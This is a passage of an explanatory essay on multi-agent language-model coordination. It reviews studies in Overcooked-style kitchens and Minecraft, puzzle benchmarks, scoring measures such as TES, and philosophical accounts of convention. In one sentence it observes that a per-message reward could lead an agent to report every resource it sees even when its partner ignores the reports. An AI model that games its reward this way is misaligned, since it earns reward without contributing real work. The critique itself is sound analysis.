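where τ is the probability that some teammates haven't noticed, C_mt is the cost of their carrying on regardless, and C_c is the cost of the message. Suppose a cook has served the last soup, there is a 30% chance that the other cook hasn't noticed, and a cook who hasn't noticed will waste ten timesteps fetching onions. The expected waste is 0.3 × 10 = 3 timesteps, so a message that takes two timesteps is worth sending and one that takes four isn't. In the open kitchen τ is zero, and no message with a cost is worth sending.

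The rule is only approximate, and Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM tended to communicate too much in a wide range of situations. Their exact criterion compares the team's expected reward with and without the message, but computing it means summing over every history the team might have had and every future it might face, which quickly becomes impractical.

### Thirty dishes

Information theory can measure how much a silent partner is missing. Suppose a cook at the stove sees the order, while a helper with all the ingredients doesn't. The menu has 30 dishes, all equally likely. The helper lacks

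log₂(30) ≈ 4.9 bits

A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Five well-chosen questions would always identify the dish, since five answers can distinguish 2⁵ = 32 possibilities.

In Forced Coordination, the kitchen only ever serves onion soup, so the helper is missing no information about the order (log₂(1) = 0 bits) and can follow a fixed routine without talking. Adding 29 recipes wouldn't create a need for messages if both cooks could read the order, because the helper would still know what to make.

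The figure also falls when some orders are more common than others. If half of all orders are for tomato soup and the rest are spread evenly over the other 29 dishes, the helper lacks about 3.4 bits. The helper only needs to know what to fetch, so if all 30 dishes used the same ingredients and differed only in how the stove cook prepared them, the helper could again work without being told the order.

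A silent team can still complete the task when the helper lacks 4.9 bits of information. The helper can put out the ingredients for one dish after another until the stove cook picks something up. If it never repeats a dish, it will reach the right one after 15.5 tries on average. The team always succeeds if it has unlimited time, but with time for only three tries it succeeds in one order out of ten. Whether a task needs messages therefore depends on how much wrong guesses hurt the team's performance, as well as on who knows what. A designer who wants agents to talk has to make wrong guesses hurt performance a lot.

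### An object on the counter

The stove cook can also tell the helper about the order without a message channel, by putting an empty tomato can on the counter. Or, if the counter has five places that can each hold a plate or stay empty, the cook can display 32 different patterns, enough for the whole menu.

Pynadath and Tambe recognized that ordinary actions can act as signals, but they still classified a team with no separate message channel as having no communication, which simplifies the mathematics. In an experiment, agents may therefore still communicate through their actions after the channel is switched off.

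It's hard to separate signals from ordinary work, because almost every handover carries some information. A cut pumpkin on the counter is an ingredient, but it also shows that the left cook has finished cutting. The row of plates is more clearly a signal, since arranging plates in a pattern doesn't help make the soup and is useful only if somebody reads the pattern. Both cooks need to know the code, and if they can't talk, they must either have agreed on it earlier or learn it by trial and error. The tomato can needs less preparation because a helper might guess what it means.

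To rule out such signals, an experimenter could hide the counter until the partner reaches it, or let each cook put down only items the recipe calls for. Even then, a cook could signal through the order or timing of its handovers.

### Divided tools and recipes in Minecraft

Few tests that divide tools or knowledge between language models have measured how well the team does without messages. *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025) introduces MineCollab, a benchmark with three kinds of task set in Minecraft, a video game where players gather materials and make things from them. Agents talk in pairs and act through commands, such as one that gives a partner four logs.

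In the crafting tasks, the agents start with different materials. If they have to make a bookshelf, one may have the books and the other the planks. In the construction tasks, the agents have a blueprint, but one may be able to handle only stone and the other only wood. In the cooking tasks, all the agents can reach the same crops, animals, furnace and smoker. White and colleagues state that every task needs at least two agents. But their description of ordinary cooking gives no reason, except perhaps lack of time, why one agent couldn't prepare the whole meal.

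A harder cooking variant, "Hell's Kitchen", divides the recipes instead. An agent that has to bake a cake may hold the recipe for a baked potato, while its partner has to bake the potato and holds the cake recipe. Some crafting tasks similarly hide the crafting plan from an agent.

White and colleagues found that success fell by about 15% in both cooking and crafting, for all the models, when agents had to communicate detailed plans. The comparison is useful because it changes which agents have the plan but leaves the materials the same. Some agents never asked for the missing plan, and others received it but failed to carry it out. The drop may understate how hard it is to share a recipe, since a language model may have learned Minecraft recipes in training that its instructions leave out. All the models date from 2024, so the drop may well be smaller for newer ones.

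The main experiments don't include a condition without messages, so they can't show how much the conversations helped. The agents also had instructions to start a conversation immediately and share their resources, so they would probably have talked even if the task hadn't required it.

The crafting tasks also show that dividing resources can hide information by accident. On the small grid of Overcooked-AI, each cook can see what the other is carrying. But in Minecraft, an agent doesn't automatically know what is in its partner's inventory, so the two have to tell each other or follow a convention that needs no messages, such as "give everything to the first player".

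As teams grew from two to five agents, success in cooking and crafting fell from as high as 90% to below 30%. Agents duplicated each other's work, competed for the furnace and lost track of who had what.

### One agent for wood, another for stone

In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) trained pairs of small language models on a gathering task. The map is a grid of between 8 × 8 and 10 × 10 cells, containing wood, stone and iron. One agent can harvest only wood, and the other only stone and iron. Each sees only two cells in any direction. In each of four turns, an agent can tell its partner about resources it has seen, walk up to four cells, and harvest up to two targets near where it stops. The team succeeds if it collects enough of all three resources.

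The tools make cooperation necessary whenever the target includes wood and something else. Chen, Liu and Amato argue that communication is necessary too, because an agent may see resources that only its partner can harvest. That makes messages useful but not necessary, because the agent that cuts wood can also look for trees itself, and on a small map it may find enough. The published comparison doesn't include a run without messages, which would have tested this.

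A single trained agent succeeded in 70.1% of runs, a team trained by an existing method in 78.4%, and a team trained by the new method in 92.8%. The single agent serves as a solo baseline. It must have had both sets of tools, because otherwise it could not have met a target that mixed wood with stone. The new method gives each agent a small extra network that estimates where resources are and what the partner will do next, so the gain over the older method is evidence that keeping track of the situation and the partner helps. The evidence about messages is weaker, because a team of two can walk and harvest twice as much per turn as one agent, and the test set had only seven maps.

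Another problem is that the training reward gives agents 0.1 for each useful message about a resource, on top of much larger rewards for collecting things and finishing. An agent could therefore learn to report every tree it sees even if its partner ignored the messages.

In another task from the same work, one agent (the explorer) can search and read a set of files, and the other (the editor) can only change them. The editor cannot list the files, so it depends on the explorer for their locations. The software also blocks the editor from moving, copying or deleting a file unless it learned the file's location in an earlier turn. This rule makes a message necessary for those operations. Without the channel, the team would fail even if the editor guessed the location correctly.

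In the file task, the division lowered performance under the older training method. Its teams succeeded in 58.9% of runs, compared with 66.9% for a single agent that could both read and write. Teams trained by the new method succeeded in 73.0%.

### Einstein puzzles without words

*Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) did include a condition without messages. The game adapts a logic puzzle to a tabletop and divides both resources and information. Two players sit on opposite sides of a table with a bin in each corner. Each can reach its own side, its own two bins and a common area in the middle. Some objects have to end up on the other player's side, so the players need to hand them over.

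The rules that determine where the objects belong are also divided between the players. One player might know that the bear and the car go in the same bin, and the other that the car and the ball go in diagonally opposite bins. Another rule assigns one object to a specific bin. Together the rules allow exactly one arrangement. The players take turns, and moving an object, sharing a rule and asking about an object each use a turn.

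Peng and colleagues trained three small models on solved games and tested them on 300 new ones with four, five or six objects. The table compares pairs that could both share and ask with pairs that could do neither. The figures in brackets are for agents with a checking program, which filtered proposed moves using the game's rules, earlier messages and what the agent could deduce from the rules it knew.

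| Model | Success with messages | Success without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, answering directly | 13.7% (32.3%) | 81.3% (97.7%) |
| Llama 3.1, answering directly | 27.3% (53.0%) | 84.7% (94.3%) |
| Qwen 2.5, answering directly | 27.0% (47.0%) | 34.7% (61.3%) |
| Llama 3, reasoning first | 29.7% (70.0%) | 33.3% (73.0%) |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning first | 58.7% (89.3%) | 38.3% (54.3%) |
| Qwen 2.5, reasoning first | 44.7% (81.0%) | 39.7% (65.3%) |

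The best silent pairs beat every pair that could talk, although both the tools and the knowledge were divided. They were no better at logic, since without the checking program, the best silent agents misapplied the rules in about 27% of their steps and the best talking agents in about 28%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the Llama models had memorized common patterns of moves, and that silent pairs did well by trying repeatedly and avoiding communication mistakes.

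The game also makes guessing fairly easy, because each object has only four possible destinations (two bits of information), compared with 30 dishes in the imaginary kitchen. The agents that talked often wasted their turns. When they could both share and ask, 60% of the facts they offered were redundant, and when they could only share, 79% were. So the results show that these puzzles don't require messages, but they give little evidence of how much two skilled communicators could gain from them.

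Success also depended on what each agent was allowed to say. With the checking program, pairs in which both agents could share and ask succeeded in 89.3% of games. When one agent could only volunteer rules and the other could only ask or answer, success dropped to 41.0%, because the second agent could share a rule only when asked and its partner couldn't ask.

Thirty people then played with the best agents, using the checking program throughout. They succeeded in 92.2% of games with an agent that could share and ask, and in 91.1% with a silent one, taking about 19 steps either way. But games with the silent agent had nearly twice as many rejected placements, 3.64 per game against 1.92, and people found its behavior more confusing. They tried to communicate with it about three times per game, though it never answered, and they often interpreted its moves as messages.

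An earlier workshop abstract by Peng and colleagues emphasized that communication is critical to successful collaboration. The current paper's central finding is instead the gap between whether a team succeeds and how well it collaborates. That is a better interpretation of the numbers, since a silent team can finish as often as a talking one while making more mistakes and confusing its partner.

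### Did the messages do the work?

If a team does just as well without messages, the task doesn't require them. If it does worse, it may have lost information, or removing the messages may have disrupted the agents in some other way. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) warn in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that a neural network can fail when it receives an unusual input, such as a row of zeros in place of the usual message, even if the messages were useless. Similarly, a language model instructed to consult its partner might waste its turns waiting for a reply.

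Training one team with a channel and another without avoids this problem. Lowe and colleagues consider it sufficient evidence of communication if adding a channel improves performance. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) cautions that a channel also adds network capacity, which may help agents learn even if they never use the channel to communicate. Something similar could happen with language models. A cook that writes out a plan for its partner also adds the plan to its own history, and may act more sensibly afterwards even if the partner never reads it.

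Lowe and colleagues distinguish two requirements for communication. In *positive signaling*, an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. In *positive listening*, a message changes what the receiving agent does. A helper that always says "onion" when it picks up an onion is signaling, but if the cook at the pots behaves the same way whatever the helper says, the cook isn't listening.

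They found signaling without listening in a simple experiment. Two agents played a series of one-round games, each with a new table of payoffs. Both saw the payoffs for both players, exchanged messages and then chose their actions at the same moment. The researchers measured signaling by the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

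The sum is over all message-action pairs. It is zero if an observer can learn nothing about the action from the message, and it rises as the message becomes more informative. In the smallest games it was 0.202, well above the value for random messages, so the agents appeared to be announcing their plans.

The researchers then trained new agents, replacing every message with a random one before it reached the partner. The measure hardly changed, at 0.198. The messages had become informative as a by-product of the design, because the same layers produced both the action and the message. When the researchers gave messages and actions separate networks, the measure fell to 0.028.

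To measure listening, the researchers changed the message while keeping the situation fixed, then checked whether the receiver chose a different action. In 89% of the smallest games and nearly all of the largest, the message had almost no effect. A further test suggested that the message was redundant. A network trained to predict one player's action did about as well without that player's message, since the payoffs already contained the relevant information. Unlike the cooks in a shared kitchen, the two players didn't always want the same outcome. But both could see everything that mattered, so they had little reason to listen.

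Evidence that an agent listens to messages doesn't show that the messages helped. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak demand. An agent meets Lowe and colleagues' definition if a single message changes its behavior, even if the change doesn't help the team.

An experimenter could take a team of language models in a divided kitchen and compare ordinary runs with runs in which each message is replaced by one from another game with a different order. The replacements would still look normal, and the sender would still benefit from writing its own message. If the team succeeded as often as before, the receiver probably wasn't using the content of the messages. If it succeeded less often, the receiver was using them, but the team might still have managed without messages, because a false order for pumpkin can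 do more harm than silence. The experimenter would also need runs with no messages, in which the agents know from the start that they can't talk. Both comparisons would be especially informative in the gathering task, where agents earn a small reward for useful messages whether or not anyone acts on them.

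## Collab-Overcooked, a benchmark built on two isolated kitchens

In Collab-Overcooked, two language models have to cook a dish that neither can make alone. Sun and colleagues took the floor plan of Forced Coordination, where two cooks in separate areas share only a counter, and added more tools, longer recipes and a message channel. They also gave the recipe to only one cook.

### What each cook has

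One agent, Alice, is the assistant, and the other, Bob, is the chef.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies | Ingredients and dishes | None |
| Tools | Chopping board, blender | Pot, oven |
| Shared counter | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery point | No | Yes |
| Recipe | No | Yes |
| View of both kitchens | Yes | Yes |

By Zhang and Kambhampati's definition, all 30 dishes require cooperation. The counter starts empty, every dish needs an ingredient that only Alice can fetch, and only Bob can deliver the dish. Giving Bob a chopping board wouldn't change this, because Bob still couldn't fetch that ingredient.

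The benchmark divides the tools between the agents and gives only Bob the recipe, but both agents can see the whole kitchen. At each timestep, they receive a description that includes where each agent is, what is in each tool, and which actions each agent has planned but not yet carried out. Bob can therefore see, without asking, that Alice has cut the pumpkin. Most of the useful information has to go from Bob to Alice, because she doesn't have the recipe.

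Bob would also find it hard to pass on the recipe by placing objects on the counter, because anything Bob could put there has to come from Alice first.

### Baked pumpkin soup in 16 actions

One of the dishes is pumpkin soup, which takes four steps: cutting, baking, boiling and serving. Baking and boiling each take three timesteps. Sun and colleagues wrote out the best sequence of actions for each agent. The table arranges those actions by stage.

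| Stage | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting | Picks up a pumpkin, puts it on the chopping board, cuts it, picks up the slices, puts them on the counter | |
| Baking | Picks up a dish, puts it on the counter | Picks up the slices, puts them in the oven, starts baking |
| Boiling | | Picks up the baked slices, puts them in the pot, starts cooking |
| Serving | | Picks up the dish, fills it with soup, delivers it |

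To make the soup, Alice performs seven actions and Bob nine. Five of these actions carry out the recipe's first line, all in Alice's kitchen, though only Bob can read that line. The soup also takes two handovers, one for the slices and one for the dish.

Sun and colleagues call Alice's seven actions "collaborative", because Alice performs them to help Bob carry out the recipe. They sort the 30 dishes into six levels by the number of such actions, with five dishes at each level. The dishes at a level follow the same steps with different ingredients, so a model's familiarity with, say, potatoes shouldn't decide its score. The simplest dishes, such as a boiled egg, need two collaborative actions, and the pumpkin soup is at level 3. (The preprint contains two different counts for the hardest levels, 12 or 14 actions at level 5 and 17 or 19 at level 6.)

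### From text to action

At each turn, a program gives the model a prompt of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The prompt contains the rules, the state of the kitchen, earlier messages and a record of the agent's successful actions. Bob's prompt also includes the recipe and a list of the actions Alice can perform. The model then writes an analysis of the situation, a plan and, optionally, a message.

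The plan can only contain commands from a fixed list, such as `pickup(pumpkin, ingredient_dispenser)`. Alice has six commands and Bob has eight. Both can pick up an object, put it on the counter or in a tool, and wait. Only Alice can cut and stir, and only Bob can cook, bake, fill a dish and deliver.

To ask for help, an agent has to write the partner's command inside a request, with one request for each action. If Bob wants an apple, it writes:

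`request('pickup(apple, ingredient_dispenser)'); request('place_obj_on_counter()')`

Bob also writes an ordinary sentence to Alice, but the program scores the commands, so the benchmark partly tests whether a model can follow a format given in its prompt.

If an agent writes a message, both agents enter a message channel and take turns speaking. The conversation stops when one of them writes an end marker or the pair reaches the maximum number of rounds. Each agent then makes a plan based on the conversation.

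A validator with fixed rules checks the planned actions before they take effect. If an agent uses the wrong name for a tool, or tries an action that the state of the kitchen doesn't allow, the validator returns an error message. The agent then tries again until the action is valid or it runs out of attempts. It also keeps notes on its errors for later turns.

The team has to finish within 1.5 times the shortest possible time, so if a perfect team could serve a dish in 20 timesteps, the limit is 30. Sun and colleagues tested other limits with two models. GPT-4o failed most of the tasks when it had only the shortest possible time, but completed most tasks in the first four levels when it had 1.5 or 2 times as long. The extra time did little for Llama 3.1 70B on the hardest dishes, so they chose 1.5 to reduce computation.

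### How the scoring works

A run succeeds if the team delivers the right dish in time. To measure progress within a run, Sun and colleagues compare each agent's actions with the reference sequences that they wrote by hand. The *trajectory efficiency score* (TES) is

TES = max (1 + β²)D / (m + β²n)

where m is the number of actions in the reference sequence, n is the number the agent has performed, and D is the number of reference actions the agent has matched. The maximum is over all the reference sequences for the dish. The constant β, which Sun and colleagues set to 0.95, controls how much unnecessary actions lower the score.

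D counts matches only from the start of the reference sequence, with no gaps. An agent can do something irrelevant between two matching actions, but it can't skip a reference action and get credit for later ones. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with some tofu:

| | Reference | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up tofu | Pick up tofu |
| 2 | Put it on the chopping board | Put it on the chopping board |
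| 3 | Cut it | Cut it |
| 4 | Pick up the chopped tofu | Pick up an egg |
| 5 | Put the object on the counter | Put the object on the counter |

The agent has matched the first three reference actions, so D = 3, while m and n are both 5. The score is

TES = (1 + β²) × 3 / (5 + β² × 5) = 3/5 = 0.6

ROUGE-L, a common measure of how well two sequences match, gives 0.8 because it allows gaps and counts the fifth action as a match. Here 0.6 is the better score, because putting an egg on the counter doesn't help. If the agent then goes back, picks up the chopped tofu and puts that on the counter, D rises to 5 and n to 7. The score becomes 0.84, which is below 1 because of the two wasted actions.

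*Progress completeness* is the average of the two agents' TES at the end of a run. To judge a single contribution, Sun and colleagues use the *incremental trajectory efficiency score* (ITES), the change in TES when an action or a group of actions is added to an agent's history:

ITES(a, h) = TES(h with a added) − TES(h)

Suppose Alice has picked up a pumpkin and put it on the chopping board, the first two of Alice's seven reference actions for the soup. Alice's TES is now 0.43. Cutting the pumpkin next would raise it to 0.59, an ITES of 0.16. Picking up a dish instead would lower it to 0.39, an ITES of −0.04.

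The final two measures record whether requests and responses made progress:

Initiating capability = (1/N) Σ 1[ITES(request) > 0]

Responding capability = (1/N) Σ 1[ITES(response) > 0]

N is the number of collaborations the task requires. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise, so each measure is the share of collaborations in which the request or response raised the TES of the agent that performs the actions.

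### What counts as correct

A request is therefore "correct" only if it moves the partner along a sequence that Sun and colleagues wrote down in advance, which is a stricter test than whether the request was useful. The pumpkin soup has only one reference sequence, in which Alice fetches the dish last. If Bob asks for the dish first and the pumpkin afterwards, both requests count as failures because neither matches the start of the sequence, even though the counter has room for both items and Bob will need the dish eventually. Alice would send over everything Bob needed and still finish with a TES of 5/7, or 0.71. The reference sequences describe the fastest way to make each dish, so a slower plan that works is scored as partly wrong.

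The scoring can also be lenient, because a request counts as correct if it makes any net progress. In one run with DeepSeek-V3, Bob asked Alice to pick up a cauliflower, put it on the chopping board, cut it and put it on the counter, but forgot to ask Alice to pick up the slices before the last step. Sun and colleagues still counted the request as correct, which fits their formula because the first three actions make progress. Alice then called the ingredient dispenser "dispenser", which isn't a valid name, and they counted this as a failure to respond. Alice did make an error, but its analysis shows that it had understood the request and meant to help.

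In another run, Bob asked Alice to cut a pumpkin but left out the step of putting it on the chopping board first. The request counted as wrong, but Alice noticed the gap, added the missing action, and received credit for a correct response. Bob made the same mistake with an eggplant, but this time Alice copied the faulty instructions and both agents failed. The two runs are good evidence about coordination because they distinguish adapting to a partner's mistake from merely obeying.

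Sun and colleagues acknowledge that writing out every good sequence is feasible only because their tasks follow fixed steps. In a more complicated environment, a designer could list only some of the good sequences, and teams that used the others would score lower.

### Results by level

The figures below come from the May 2025 preprint, whose main table covers ten models, all from 2024 or earlier. The conference version, which Sun and colleagues published in November 2025, covers 13. Each model played both Alice and Bob and attempted each dish ten times, so each success rate is based on 50 runs. The human players, shown in the last column, had ten seconds per timestep to talk, think and choose an action.

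| Level | Example | Fewest actions | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B | Human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boiled egg | 7 | 94% | 88% | 78% | 70% | 100% |
| 2 | Baked potato slices | 10 | 86% | 76% | 64% | 42% | 100% |
| 3 | Baked pumpkin soup | 16 | 68% | 56% | 14% | 22% | 90% |
| 4 | Sliced pumpkin and chickpea stew | 17 | 34% | 22% | 8% | 6% | 100% |
| 5 | Mashed potato and pea patty | 27 | 2% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
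| 6 | Potato, carrot and onion patty | 34 | 4% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Smaller models did much worse. Llama 3.1 8B finished 4% of the simplest dishes and none of the others. DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025 that reasons at length before answering, had the best results overall but used 18.6 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. Reasoning didn't always help, though. The reasoning model o1-mini finished 70% of level 1 dishes but only 2% of level 2 dishes.

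Longer recipes give a team more chances to make a mistake, but length alone can't explain the drop in success. GPT-4o succeeded in 94% of runs at level 1, where a dish takes seven actions. If each additional action had carried the same risk, it would have finished about 74% of the dishes at level 6, but it finished only 4%. Its success rate also halved between levels 3 and 4, although their recipes are nearly the same length. Making the pumpkin soup means passing one ingredient through a series of tools, while the stew needs two ingredients, only one of them sliced. Having to keep track of two ingredients may have caused this drop, although the stew also needs two more collaborative actions.

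Teams that failed didn't always get stuck right away. At level 5, GPT-4o finished only one run in 50, but its average progress completeness was 29 out of 100.

Ten human volunteers worked in five pairs, and each pair cooked two dishes from every level. They received the same information as the models through a graphical interface. When they had 20 seconds per timestep instead of ten, their progress completeness at level 6 rose from 85.6 to 95.1. With ten runs per level, the difference between 90% and 100% success is a single run, so their success rate shows no clear decline as difficulty increases.

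The comparison favors the people in some ways. They spoke instead of writing, didn't have to enter their actions before time ran out, and could apply what they learned from one dish to the next. Still, two people could clearly manage the hardest dishes with this division of tools and knowledge, so the models' failures on those dishes weren't due to an impossible design.

### Responding is easier than initiating

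Most models with at least 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) scored higher on responding than on initiating. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' skill at following instructions and conclude that initiating collaboration is the main bottleneck.

This is probably right about where teams went wrong, but the two scores measure very different work. To make the pumpkin soup, Bob has to work out which step of the recipe comes next, notice that it belongs in Alice's kitchen, and turn "cut a pumpkin into slices" into five commands. If Bob gets this right, Alice only needs to copy the commands. The difference between the scores may show that models are better at copying a plan than at making one, whether or not the plan involves a partner.

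The human pairs had the same roles, but their initiating and responding scores were much closer. With ten seconds per timestep, the responding score was never more than five points above the initiating score, and at level 4 it was slightly below. So Bob's job doesn't have to produce a large gap, and something about making requests seems to have been especially hard for these models.

The measures are strict. At level 1, human pairs delivered every dish in time but scored only 87.1 out of 100 for initiating, so a model's initiating score of 87 on such a dish would not indicate a problem.

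### Newer models

Much stronger models have appeared since and may no longer fail at level 5, but few newer results from the same benchmark are available. *Beyond Task Success*, a 2026 extension that adds kitchens where cooperation is optional, reports that models from three families often take redundant actions and leave requests unfulfilled even when their task success is high.

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used the same six levels but removed the division between the kitchens. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, shared every tool and couldn't exchange messages. They had 50 timesteps to serve as many dishes as they could. With a prompt that told them to reason and then act, they averaged 4.93 dishes per run at level 1, 2.13 at level 3 and 1.07 at level 6. A prompt that had each agent work out the division of labor from its role and the state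 of the kitchen raised these averages to 6.47, 3.40 and 1.20.

Yuan and colleagues counted dishes because, in their words, "success saturates". That can't be true of every condition. The simple prompt averaged only 0.60 dishes at level 5, so at least 40% of those runs served nothing. But the averages at level 6 suggest that a small model from 2026 can often follow a recipe that GPT-4o nearly always failed. We can't tell from these averages how much of the improvement came from the newer model and how much from opening up the kitchen.

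Other cooking games remain difficult for the latest models. In *DuoCook* (2026), one model looks at images of a kitchen and controls both cooks. The best of the five models tested, GPT-6 Astra, completed 35.0% of the orders, and no run completed all four of its orders. Since a single model makes every decision, these failures suggest that these games can be hard for reasons other than cooperation between agents.

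### Why requests go wrong

Sun and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out why collaboration gets worse during a recipe. They focused on the first step of level 3 dishes, where Bob has to get Alice to do five things in order: pick up an ingredient, put it in a tool, cut or stir it, pick it up again and put it on the counter.

In the first experiment, Sun and colleagues took situations from earlier runs and tested four models on each of the five actions separately. They used five situations for each action and gave each model 20 attempts at each situation. All the models did well on the first action and worse on later ones. Sun and colleagues then sorted the wrong requests by hand. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B increasingly asked for an action too early or for something Alice had already done. Bad requests from Bob also tended to produce bad responses from Alice.

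One possible explanation is that Bob couldn't translate a general instruction into commands. The second experiment removed this difficulty. It used a recipe rewritten with one line for each action, such as "Pick up a bell pepper" and "Place bell pepper on chopping board". Performance still declined along the sequence, so translation can't be the whole problem.

The third experiment tested whether the later actions were harder in themselves. Sun and colleagues moved each of them to the start of the recipe. For example, putting the pepper on the chopping board became the first step instead of the second. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B then did about as well on these actions as on the original first step.

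These results fit a problem with tracking progress better than an inability to cooperate. If Bob didn't understand that it needed Alice, or couldn't put a request into the right form, moving the request to the start shouldn't help much. It should help if Bob has trouble tracking progress, because at the first step Bob has no earlier steps to track. Asking too early and asking twice are also the mistakes one would expect from an agent that has lost track of which steps are done.

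Sun and colleagues suggest that training may have made the models better at the beginnings of sequences, or that the models struggle to keep a consistent picture of a long task. Neither explanation is specific to teamwork, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

But keeping track of a recipe is harder when someone else is carrying it out. Bob's prompt lists Bob's own successful actions but not Alice's. That list stays empty during the first five actions of the pumpkin soup, so Bob has to infer Alice's progress from the state of the kitchen and their earlier messages. In the DeepSeek-V3 run where Bob forgot to have the pumpkin put on the chopping board, the list was still empty at timestep 11. A cook working alone would have had its own actions listed in its prompt. Following a partner's progress is part of coordination, so some of what looks like poor memory for a recipe may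 be poor coordination.

### Shifting the models' attention

Sun and colleagues also examined the attention weights of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B. These weights determine how strongly a language model draws on each part of its input when it writes a word. The researchers divided the prompt into parts, such as the recipe, the state of the kitchen and the rules for collaborating, and measured how much attention each part received as the model began its answer.

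The model tended to pay more attention to the rules for collaborating when Bob's request was correct, and to the recipe when it was wrong. Alice's successful responses were associated with attention to those rules and to the kitchen, and its failures with too much attention to Bob's instructions. This matches the eggplant run, where Alice copied a faulty request even though it could see that the chopping board was empty.

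To test whether attention caused the failures, the researchers changed the attention weights to resemble those in successful cases and had the models answer again. Between 35% and 64% of the failures improved, while answers that had been right mostly stayed right. This stability matters because a random change might fix some wrong answers by luck, but it should also spoil many right ones. The preprint doesn't report a control with random attention shifts, which would have made the case stronger.

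Sun and colleagues infer that training on single-agent tasks made the models neglect collaboration. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that these two models often gave too little weight to the part of the prompt that explained how to work together. It didn't test why, but it does count against the idea that the models failed only because they lost track of the recipe, since paying more attention to the recipe went with worse requests.

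### The missing solo baseline

The preprint doesn't report a solo baseline, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the division. GPT-4o finished 4% of the dishes at level 6. The division would explain most of its failures if a single agent with the recipe and all the tools could finish 80% of those dishes, but very few if that agent could finish only 5%.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) makes a similar objection to Overcooked-AI and several other cooperative games. Their problems are difficult even for a player with full information, so a low score reflects both the difficulty of coordinating and the difficulty of the problem. The human pairs' success doesn't answer this objection, because it shows only that people can handle both.

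Running the baseline would be simple, but the time limit would need adjusting. One cook can't fetch a dish while moving the baked slices to the pot, so a solo agent could run out of time just because it can't do two tasks at once. The experimenter could give it 1.5 times the fastest possible solo time, just as the team gets 1.5 times the fastest possible team time.

The same agent could then take the tests of the five early actions. If its performance fell from the first action to the fifth as sharply as Bob's requests did, the problem would lie in following a recipe, while a much smaller decline would point to difficulty following a partner. Another test could keep both agents but add Alice's completed actions to Bob's record. If Bob then no longer made premature or repeated requests, the better record would have fixed much of what the benchmark scores as a failure to initiate collaboration.

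## Following a protocol and coordinating

In Collab-Overcooked, a program that copied commands out of Bob's requests could do much of Alice's work without keeping track of the soup. The team could still score well as long as Bob asked for the right things. A team's success in a divided kitchen may therefore come from coordination, or from little more than one agent following a rule.

A protocol is a rule, fixed in advance, for what to send, when and in what form to send it, and how to answer. One example is "When your partner asks for an ingredient, put it on the counter." Coordination requires more, because the joint plan also has to work when the partner or the situation changes.

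Following a protocol and coordinating can look the same for a whole game. Suppose one cook repeatedly puts out three onions and then a dish, while the other makes soup. If an onion goes missing, a cook who is coordinating puts out a fourth, while one who is only following the routine puts out the dish.

### Coordinating by convention

Following a protocol and coordinating are less distinct than they sound, because people often coordinate by keeping to a rule. The philosopher David Lewis explained how in *Convention* (1969), starting from coordination problems, in which people mostly want the same outcome and there is more than one good way to reach it. When a phone call gets cut off, for example, one person has to call back while the other waits. It hardly matters who calls, but if both call they block each other, and if both wait they never reconnect.

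In Lewis's terms, a combination of actions is a *coordination equilibrium* if nobody would have been better off had any one person, including themselves, acted differently. It is *proper* if each person prefers it to any outcome they could have reached by changing only their own action. A coordination problem has at least two proper coordination equilibria. The phone call has exactly two, one for each person who might call back.

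In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off every local call after three minutes. Residents soon settled into a habit in which the original caller called back. Lewis's first definition makes such a regularity a convention if, whenever the situation comes up, three conditions hold:

- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone prefers to conform on condition that the others do.

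The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his refined definition, which adds that these facts are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The definition also requires that some other regularity could have served the same purpose.

A convention doesn't require an agreement. People can also get the expectations they need from precedent, or because one solution stands out from the rest. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes this account, and the work that followed it, as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

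If two cooks in a narrow passage both follow the rule "the lower-numbered cook goes first", they are still coordinating, because following a shared rule is one of the usual ways to solve a coordination problem.

Lewis asks for more than conformity, though. People who are party to a convention keep to it because the others do, and would do something else if the others did. An American who drives on the right at home would drive on the left in Britain. In Lewis's view, someone who conforms to the conventions of a language without any reason, as a child might, is not party to them.

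Tyler Burge thought this demanded too much understanding. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language, and argued that they still follow a convention. But even Burge held that they could have learned a different language with about as much effort. An agent that could only follow one rule would not be following a convention on either account.

Rules also leave cases unsettled sooner than one might expect. Suppose Ann called Ben yesterday, the line went dead, and Ann called back. Today Ben calls Ann and the line goes dead again. "Ann calls back" and "the original caller calls back" both describe what worked yesterday, but today Ann should call under the first rule and Ben under the second. More precedents would settle this case, but Lewis points out that no convention determines every detail of behavior. A convention about where to meet, for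 instance, leaves open whether to walk or ride there.

### Bratman's richer notion

The philosopher Michael Bratman described something more demanding in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992). *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists three defining features of his account: mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support.

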